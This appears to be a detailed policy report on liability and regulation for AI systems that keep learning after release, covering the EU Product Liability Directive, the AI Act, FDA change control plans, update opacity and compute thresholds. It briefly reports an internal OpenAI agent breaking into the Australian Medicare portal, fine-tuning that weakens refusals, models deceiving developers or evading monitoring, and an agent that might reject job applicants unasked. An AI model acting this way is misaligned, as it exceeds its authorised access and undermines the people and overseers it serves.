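| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Culpability | A self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A doctor who relied on an AI system cannot explain a diagnosis to the patient |
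| Public accountability | A government uses a private company's system, and citizens cannot find out how it reached a decision |
| Active responsibility | Engineers think only about a system's technical benefits and feel no duty to prevent harm |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Compensation wouldn't tell the patient why the doctor made that diagnosis, and software that explained the government's decisions would do little for citizens if officials didn't share the explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both lawyers who expect new liability rules to solve the whole problem and engineers who expect explainable AI to solve it.

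They also point out that a gap in culpability can arise even when the machine doesn't learn. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a carmaker, several software suppliers and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. If each of them contributes a little to a crash, each may have a reasonable excuse. Political theorists called this the problem of many hands long before modern AI, and it also occurs in large bureaucracies. People who can count on an excuse also have less reason to be careful.

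Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Under fault liability, a victim normally has to show that somebody was careless, but strict liability makes a company pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was.

Suppose a home robot has a million users and, despite every reasonable precaution, injures ten people a year at an average cost of €50,000. Under fault liability, the ten victims bear the €500,000. Under strict liability, the maker pays, and can cover the cost by charging each user 50 cents more a year. The maker also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. But strict liability can discourage useful products, especially from small firms that can't get insurance.

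### The insurance agent's model

Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which it is hard to say who should be liable. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software firm then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool, which keeps learning, and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients.

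The agent caused the change but had little chance of noticing it. Suppose the tool starts approving 80% of applicants from one group and 75% of equally qualified applicants from another. An agent who handles 20 applications from each group in a month would see about 16 approvals in one and 15 in the other. The software firm could find the problem overnight by testing the agent's version on 2,000 pairs of invented applications, with each pair identical except for details that suggest the applicant's race. On average, one group would get 100 more approvals than the other.

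| | What they could have known | Cheapest precaution | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That later training can undo safeguards | Limit what later training can change, or supply a test for bias | Usually good |
| Software firm | That this agent's version had become biased | Run the paired test regularly | Depends on its size and insurance |
| Agent | Very little from a few dozen clients | Report odd decisions | Often poor without insurance |

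If the firm hosts the tool, the firm seems the best party to hold liable. It chose to let the tool learn, it can test every agent's version, and it can restore an earlier one. It also has good reason to expect problems, since researchers have repeatedly found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The client should still be able to claim from the insurer that made the decision, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the firm.

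The answer changes if the tool runs and learns on the agent's own computer, where the firm can't see it. The agent then has most of the control but still can't run a proper test. Making the agent pay for all the harm would put the cost on the person least able to prevent it, and might discourage people from using such tools. It would make more sense to require the firm to include an automatic test that stops the tool from learning if the tool fails it.

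Wilf-Townsend sees this as the general problem with continual learning. Today, the laboratories that understand models best also create most of their abilities and safeguards, so they are a natural target for liability. If users can permanently change a model, control passes to people who know much less about it. The case would be easier if an agent had deliberately taught the tool to discriminate, since the argument for making that agent liable is strong. But courts would still have to decide how much blame the developer deserves for selling a tool that someone could change this way, and the agent might be hard to catch or have no money.

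### The EU's new product liability rules

In 2024, the European Parliament and Council adopted a new Product Liability Directive, *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC*. It extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public has a right to expect.

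The directive addresses Matthias's problem almost directly. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the maker of the robot dog couldn't escape liability just by showing that nobody had programmed it to gallop.

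Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, and being able to send updates counts as control. This gives a maker some reason to sell a robot that learns on its own and never receives updates. But a court could still find that the robot was defective from the start, because its design let it learn something dangerous.

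If continual learning changes a product substantially, the directive treats it as a new product from that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again. The change could also affect which law applies, because the new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. On a natural reading, a model released in 2025 that keeps learning could come under the new rules once it has changed enough, whereas a frozen model released the same day stays under the old ones.

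A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it takes on a manufacturer's liability. This would cover many firms that retrain models, although a firm is not liable if it proves that the damage came from a part it didn't change. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. None of them can use its terms of service to avoid liability.

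Proving that a neural network is defective could be very hard, so the directive makes it easier in some cases. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

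One remaining defence could bring back part of the responsibility gap. A maker is not liable if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. In the robot dog's case, much would depend on how the court described the defect. It may have been impossible to discover in advance that the dog would gallop. But if the defect is that the dog can change how it moves without any safe limit on its speed, any competent engineer could have found it. The directive doesn't settle how specifically the court must describe the defect.

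Countries can choose to drop this defence. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law leaves it out, as its existing law does.

Each country must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of December 4.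 EU directives generally don't create claims between private parties until a country has put them into law, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's older rules.

### Harms the directive does not cover

The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. Discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. The child hit by the robot dog is therefore covered, but the executive who missed the meeting and the clients in the insurance example are not. If a coding assistant deleted a folder, the folder's owner could claim for lost family photographs, but not for work files or anything a free backup could restore.

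AI agents that handle money are a more immediate case. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't change that, although it would make a company strictly liable if an agent it sold under its own brand injured someone. Customers who lose money have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have eased fault-based claims over AI, including for some harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish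 centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies that develop and use AI, not rules for compensating people after something goes wrong.

Recent incidents involving AI agents have extended the liability debate to harm that occurs during testing, before a product goes on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). If an internal agent broke into a European agency's website, as OpenAI's did with the Australian Medicare portal, the agency couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. An individual's claim might also fail, because a maker can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman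 has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Cases and bills in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction may be hard to apply to a language model, because training shapes both how it behaves and what it says. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

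*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the insurance example. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, says Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including race and age. Workday supplied the software to employers and did not do the hiring, but a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that it could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge had not yet found that Workday discriminated, but the rulings suggest that discrimination law can reach a software firm in the middle of the chain.

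In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. A company that substantially modified an AI system it used could be liable as if it were the developer.

California has ruled out the simplest version of Matthias's argument as a legal defence. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so a lawsuit over the robot dog would probably depend on what its maker should have expected when it let the dog change its own gait.

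## Approval rules for systems that change

Liability law deals with harm after it happens, but for riskier products the law often also requires approval before they can be sold. That approval is useful only while the product stays much the same, so a maker that changes it in an important way usually has to get it approved again. The maker of an approved heart monitor can change the colour of the case without asking anyone, but a new method of detecting an irregular heartbeat needs another review.

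Requiring a new review for each important change works for products that change every few years, but a system that learned every night would need one every day. European and American lawmakers therefore let makers include a plan for future changes in the original assessment, and only important changes outside the plan need a new assessment.

### Planned and unplanned changes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers frozen systems as well as those that learn from use.

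The Act's rules on change apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so no one outside the company has to approve the system. Many medical devices, however, need an outside inspector.

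Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

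Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, says the provider must also have assessed them, and describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems broad enough to cover stored memory as well as weight updating, since reading its own notes also changes how an assistant does its job.

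Suppose a provider plans to retrain a stroke-detection tool every month and to keep its detection rate above 92%. A new version that detects 94% of strokes needs no new assessment, but one that detects 89% is outside the plan, and the provider would presumably withhold it.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider must design it to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The lender whose model rejected a whole group after three defaults had this problem.

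Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. What they find depends heavily on which statistic they monitor. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a simulated medical model that ranked patients by risk equally well for 12 months, while the average error in its stated probabilities rose from 2 to 12 percentage points. A provider that monitored only the ranking would have missed this error, and a doctor who used the probabilities to treat everyone with a risk above 10% would have treated the wrong people.

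### Later dates and missing guidelines

These duties have no practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

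The rules cover a system that is on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt, so a company has a reason to release its product early and then leave the design alone. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

It is unclear how this exemption applies to a system that learns. According to the original Act's preamble, a significant change here means much the same as a substantial modification, and whether a change counts as one depends on what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment. A hiring tool released in 2026 may never have had that assessment. If it retrains itself every month until 2030, its provider could argue that retraining was always part of the design, and a regulator could reply that nobody assessed the plan.

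Guidelines could settle such questions. The Commission's list of documents planned for 2026, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Other items on the list are also late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk came out in May, more than three months after its deadline. The template for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights was still a draft in mid-November, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

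### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls its version a predetermined change control plan. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an early form that paired a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them safely. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts.

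The plan first describes the changes, including whether they will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same ones. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests and release of the update. It ends with an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

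For the stroke-detection tool, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models. The protocol might require at least 2,000 new scans and a detection rate of at least 92% overall and 90% among patients over 75. A version that detected 94% of strokes overall but only 87% among patients over 75 would fail, and the company could not release it under the plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, along with a plan for later modifications. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires the maker to write a protocol that sets out how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how the maker will test the changes the protocol covers. The company can improve the algorithms within those limits. Using the software to guide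 liver scans would need a new application because that is a different use.

In mid-2025, still only a small minority of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list had such plans.

A plan also replaces one approval test with a series of tests, and each gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If retraining produced an unsafe version every month for a year, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk for a single application should therefore ask for stricter tests in a plan that allows frequent updates.

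The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it, whereas under the EU's AI Act the provider of a hiring tool can write and assess its own plan without any outside review. A provider that wants freedom to make changes later has a reason to write a broad plan. It is supposed to assess everything the plan allows, but no regulator has to check that it has done so before the tool goes on sale.

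### One update in a hospital

A plan for one system may overlook its effects on others. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. An anaesthesia system uses that score to suggest doses, and a ward system uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The fourth uses the ward system's predictions to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

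The company behind the risk score retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The company's plan covered this change, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and ward systems were designed around the old scores.

Suppose the ward system treats anyone with a score of 10% or more as high-risk. It alerts staff when the heart rate passes 110 for these patients and 130 for everyone else. The old score gave a 78-year-old patient 12%, although the true risk was 8%. The new score correctly gives 8%, so the ward system moves the patient to the low-risk group. When the patient's heart rate reaches 120 that night, the system does not alert staff.

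The old cut-off worked because its developers chose it using scores that were too high. If the scores are corrected but the cut-off is not lowered, staff watch the same patient less closely than before. The anaesthesia system may also become less cautious, and the bed system may suggest sending the patient home too early. The hospital's care has changed even though no single system has had a substantial modification.

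Each company can show that it followed the rules. Article 72 does require a provider's monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the company that provides the risk score can't ignore the problem entirely. But it may not know which systems the hospital has connected to its product, and CERRE notes that the Act contains little about how companies should tell each other about changes.

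The hospital can best catch the error, because only it can see all four systems working together. Before switching to the new score, it could run last month's 1,000 patients through both versions and compare the alerts. If 60 patients would have lost an alert, doctors could review those cases and ask the ward system's maker to change the cut-off. This check seems to take fairly little work, though a small hospital may not have the staff to do it.

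### Retraining a hiring tool

CERRE's other main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Under its reading of the Act, some later changes are much easier to classify than others:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Judging current staff for promotion, using attendance records and video | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it |
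| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Unclear, because the tool still ranks applicants but affects more people |
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Probably not, if the plan covered it and the results stay within its limits |
| Lowering the score needed for the shortlist | Unclear, unless the assessment covered that range of settings |
| Replacing the language model inside the tool | Depends on whether the provider anticipated the replacement |

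Small shifts can add up even in routine retraining, which seems the most innocent of these changes. Suppose the tool at first shortlists 20% of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. The provider's plan allows monthly retraining as long as no update moves either group's rate by more than one percentage point. If one group's rate falls by half a point each month and the other's stays the same, every update passes, and after a year the tool shortlists 14% of the first group and 20% of the second.

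The provider could prevent this by comparing each version with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed. A limit of one point from the original would stop the third update. CERRE similarly suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification.

Otherwise, CERRE wants routine changes to stay outside the regime, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. This is sensible, since companies would leave bugs unfixed if every fix were expensive. But CERRE's members include technology companies as well as regulators, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series. These companies would benefit from a light regime, which is a reason to look carefully at which changes the paper would exempt.

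A provider may also want to try an update on some real applicants before releasing it to everyone. The Act exempts research and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, such testing requires a testing plan, registration and the consent of the people involved. CERRE points out that an A/B test inside a product already on sale could count either as research or as use of the modified system. If it counts as use, the provider might need a new assessment before testing whether the update works.

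### The same patient, a different answer

An update can stay within its plan and still confuse the people who use the system. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when a system gives a new answer to the same input and an expert user can't explain why.

Update opacity makes it hard to tell how an update has changed a system's answers, whereas ordinary opacity makes it hard to explain one answer. Update opacity matters because people learn from experience when to trust a tool. A doctor may discover over several months that a system gives too many warnings about older patients, and start to discount some of them. If an update fixes the fault without the doctor knowing, the doctor may keep discounting warnings that are now correct, which could harm patients.

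Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves a little and stays within the approved limits, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

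Four days later, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about the update follows the system's advice to keep a patient under observation. The patient, who should have been transferred, gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it first installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the update.

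Two hospitals with the same product can also get different answers on the same day if each copy learns from local patients. A doctor who moves between them may need to relearn how to use the system, even though its name and screen are the same.

### Which updates to disclose

Telling users about every update would not help much, because busy doctors would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold instead. Before release, the provider chooses several measures of how well the system works and divides the possible results into levels. A change that moves the system to a different level leads to a response such as a new assessment or a return to the previous version. For smaller changes, the provider calculates how far the measures have moved since release. In the simplest version, the rule is to disclose an update if

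Σₖ |mₖ(tᵢ) − mₖ(t₀)| > ε

Here mₖ(t₀) is the value of measure k at release, mₖ(tᵢ) is its value after update i, and ε is the threshold. The provider adds up the sizes of all the changes, whether they are good or bad. The stroke system's figures might look like this:

| Measure | At release | After the update | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| Unnecessary transfers | 8% | 7% | 1 |
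| Patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 30% | 38% | 8 |

The total is 10 points, so if the threshold is 5, the provider has to disclose the update. On the screen they use for these decisions, doctors would see a short notice that advice for patients over 75 may differ, with a link to a summary. Hospital managers and auditors would get more detail, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the information.

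The rule is a good way to avoid both silence and constant notices, but it depends heavily on the choice of measures. Without the row for patients over 75, the total would be 2 points and nobody would hear about the update. The provider therefore has to guess which groups of patients a future update might affect.

Averages can also hide the changes that cause update opacity. Suppose the system recommends transfer for 300 of 1,000 patients. An update reverses that advice for 50 of them and recommends transfer for 50 others. The rate of transfer recommendations is still 30%, so the rule detects no change in it, although 100 patients would now get different advice. It would be better to measure how often the update changes the recommendation across a fixed set of past cases. In this example, that share is 10%. This measure is closer to Hatherley's definition, and it doesn't require anyone to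 guess which patients will be affected.

Comparing every version with the original catches slow drift, but it can produce repeated notices. Once an update has moved the measures 10 points from their starting values, the next update will also exceed the threshold even if it changes nothing. The provider could fix this by measuring the distance from the last version it told users about. It should also keep the comparison with the original, which shows how far the system has moved from the version the provider assessed.

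### Changes nobody planned for

A plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw. For a learning system, the provider usually knows how the weights will change (monthly retraining on recent scans, for example) but not everything the new weights will do. The plan can set limits on the results as well as the training method, but only for behaviour the provider measures.

Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often weakened a model's refusals. If a company's plan had allowed such training and required only that the model stay accurate on its main task, many of the weakened versions would probably have passed. Adding a test for refusals would catch that fault, but a company may not foresee every fault it needs to test for. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to have thought of including a limit on goblins.

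This is a smaller problem for a narrow product. The stroke system can give only three recommendations, and its maker can test them on thousands of past patients, grouped by age, hospital and type of scanner. Some surprises will remain, but the plan can cover most of what matters.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to fit into the scheme because people use it to write poems, fix code and ask about chest pains. The Act's test for substantial modification compares a changed system with its intended purpose and original conformity assessment, but a general-purpose system normally has no single purpose and no such assessment. Providers of the underlying models have separate duties, and whether the strictest ones apply depends partly on how much computing power was used in training.

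Under the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. Under the July amendments, the original provider must supply documents, describe known faults and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could avoid most of this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, although CERRE thinks the company may still have duties as a supplier.

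How the rules apply to everyday use is less clear. If a company gives all its staff a chatbot, people in the hiring department may use it to summarise applications and later to compare candidates. The chatbot then influences who gets a job, though nobody decided to install a hiring tool. An AI agent could take on this role without its user noticing. If asked to deal with a full inbox, it might sort job applications along with the other emails and send rejections to the weakest candidates. CERRE says the Act is not well suited to a system whose real purpose comes from its own behaviour, and it asks the Commission for guidance on who would be responsible.

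Regulators could avoid part of the problem by comparing versions on behaviour that matters in every use, such as refusing dangerous requests or asking before deleting files. A provider's plan could then allow any update that kept those results within agreed limits. A hospital would still have to keep a set of its own patients' notes and test each new version on them to check that it summarised them as accurately as the old one.

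## Whether to regulate models, systems or companies

People use general-purpose models for almost anything, so lawmakers can't identify the riskiest ones by their intended purpose, the way they can with hiring tools. The EU, California and New York instead look at how much computing power a developer used to train the model.

### Why the laws count operations

The laws measure computing in operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations, and training one with 300 billion weights on 56 trillion tokens takes about 10^26.

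Scaling laws link more computing to lower loss, so the total computing used in training is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do. A developer can also calculate that total before training starts, whereas nobody can test for a dangerous skill until the model exists. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires state officials to review its computing threshold every year. They must consider whether developers can apply the threshold early, whether it is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

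The amount of computing used to train a model is hard for outsiders to check. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the large laboratories usually keep their totals secret, and outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's.

### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
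|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Every provider above the threshold | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to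 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 requires every developer above its threshold to publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

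New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk describes it as close to California's law. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and large developers must also register with the state and help fund a new office to administer the Act. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The original penalties were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice a $1 million fine, so these laws probably rely more on publicity than on punishment. Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

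### Counting later training

SB 53 adds together the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. Davis Polk says New York's law also counts later training. The EU Act's preamble counts computing meant to improve a model before release, including computing used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the provider after release as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that retrains the model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

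Suppose a developer updates a 100-billion-weight model every five hours, using 5 billion tokens of user feedback each time. Each update takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, and a year of updates takes about 5 × 10^24. A model whose original training took 9.5 × 10^25 operations would cross California's threshold of 10^26 in just under a year, although each update is small. A model that started at 5 × 10^25 would need more than nine years. Counting later training toward the threshold therefore matters mainly for models that were already close to it.

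The total also gives very little information about what the later training did. The harmless fine-tuning that weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' models must have used only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts only the developer's own changes, so any learning by personal copies on users' own computers would not count towards the developer's total.

SB 53 requires every large developer to explain in its plan how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that releases several versions a day can therefore largely choose its own test, although it has to publish the test and follow it.

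### What Kaplan's figures imply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the company's training in a post about ways to slow AI development if safety work falls behind (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so comparing it with California's threshold is reasonable.

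SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. A reply in the same forum thread points out that "most" doesn't include every model, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more training compute. A company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, and Anthropic easily passes the revenue test.

But most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. If Anthropic trained a new Claude model with 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not require a report on it, however capable it was. If the model then caused a serious incident, a report to the state would be "encouraged, but not required". New York's threshold will leave the same gap in January. In the EU, the model would be well above the threshold of 10^25, so Anthropic would have the full set of duties. For a Claude model below that threshold, Anthropic would have those duties only if the Commission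 decided to include the model.

McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. But lowering the threshold might not have brought the breach under regulation either. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents covers death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company, with no injuries and damage far below $1 billion, may well not qualify.

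Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the change to affect it more than most of them.

A small model can also cheaply gain much of a large model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), which has no separate rule for distilled models. The EU's count of training computation handles distillation better because it includes the computing used by the large model to generate the training data.

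OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, but it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, which can matter considerably. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

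Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. This combination would describe the danger better, but it would be a much worse way to decide whom a law covers, because developers would learn whether the law applied only after building the model. It probably makes more sense to keep a low computing threshold for deciding who has to run tests, and to base any further obligations on the results.

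### Gains that training does not count

Even an accurate total of training compute would leave out abilities that people add around a model. Goemans and colleagues describe three sources of such gains, one of which is using more compute when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Those extra tokens would not count towards a training threshold.

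Tools and surrounding software are another source. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Claude Code. Building the first such system takes skill and money, but a good design can spread freely once people know how it works.

The last source is restricted material, such as classified data on software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If a model trained with 10^24 operations gained that much on a dangerous task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 10^27, but its official count of training operations would hardly change. Few people have access to such material, and it is hard for anyone else to estimate how much it would improve a model.

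They list continual learning separately, as a possible future source. They mostly use the term to mean changes to the weights, so a coding assistant that improves by saving notes would fit better under surrounding software.

### Five places to put the duty

Suppose a drug company uses a model that learns from its scientists' work. After six months, the company's copy can help design a dangerous virus, which the version at release couldn't do. Wilf-Townsend raises a similar possibility. Regulators could put duties on five different things:

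| Object of the rule | What the rule might require | Would it catch the changed copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer tests it before release | No, because the skill appeared later |
| System | The firm selling the laboratory software tests the whole product | Yes, if the firm hosts the copy and keeps testing it |
| Company | The developer has staff, policies and committees for managing risk | Indirectly, if they lead it to limit what copies can learn |
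| Agent | The copy has a traceable identity and limits on what it may do | No, but the limits could stop it ordering materials |
| Cloud provider | The provider watches for suspicious use of its computers | Perhaps, but not if the drug company runs the copy itself |

Rules for systems seem the best fit for AI that learns from its interactions, but thousands of firms build products on other companies' models, and most of those products add no dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues would apply the heavier duties only to the few that do, though they admit that those products are hard to identify.

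Rules for companies avoid that search. They apply to everything a developer does, including its internal use of unreleased models, which is where OpenAI's agents caused trouble. Wilf-Townsend objects that such rules also weaken if models change significantly after release, because the rules govern what the developer did before those changes. As with the insurance agent's tool, the objection is strong when the model learns on a user's own computer and weaker when the developer hosts every copy.

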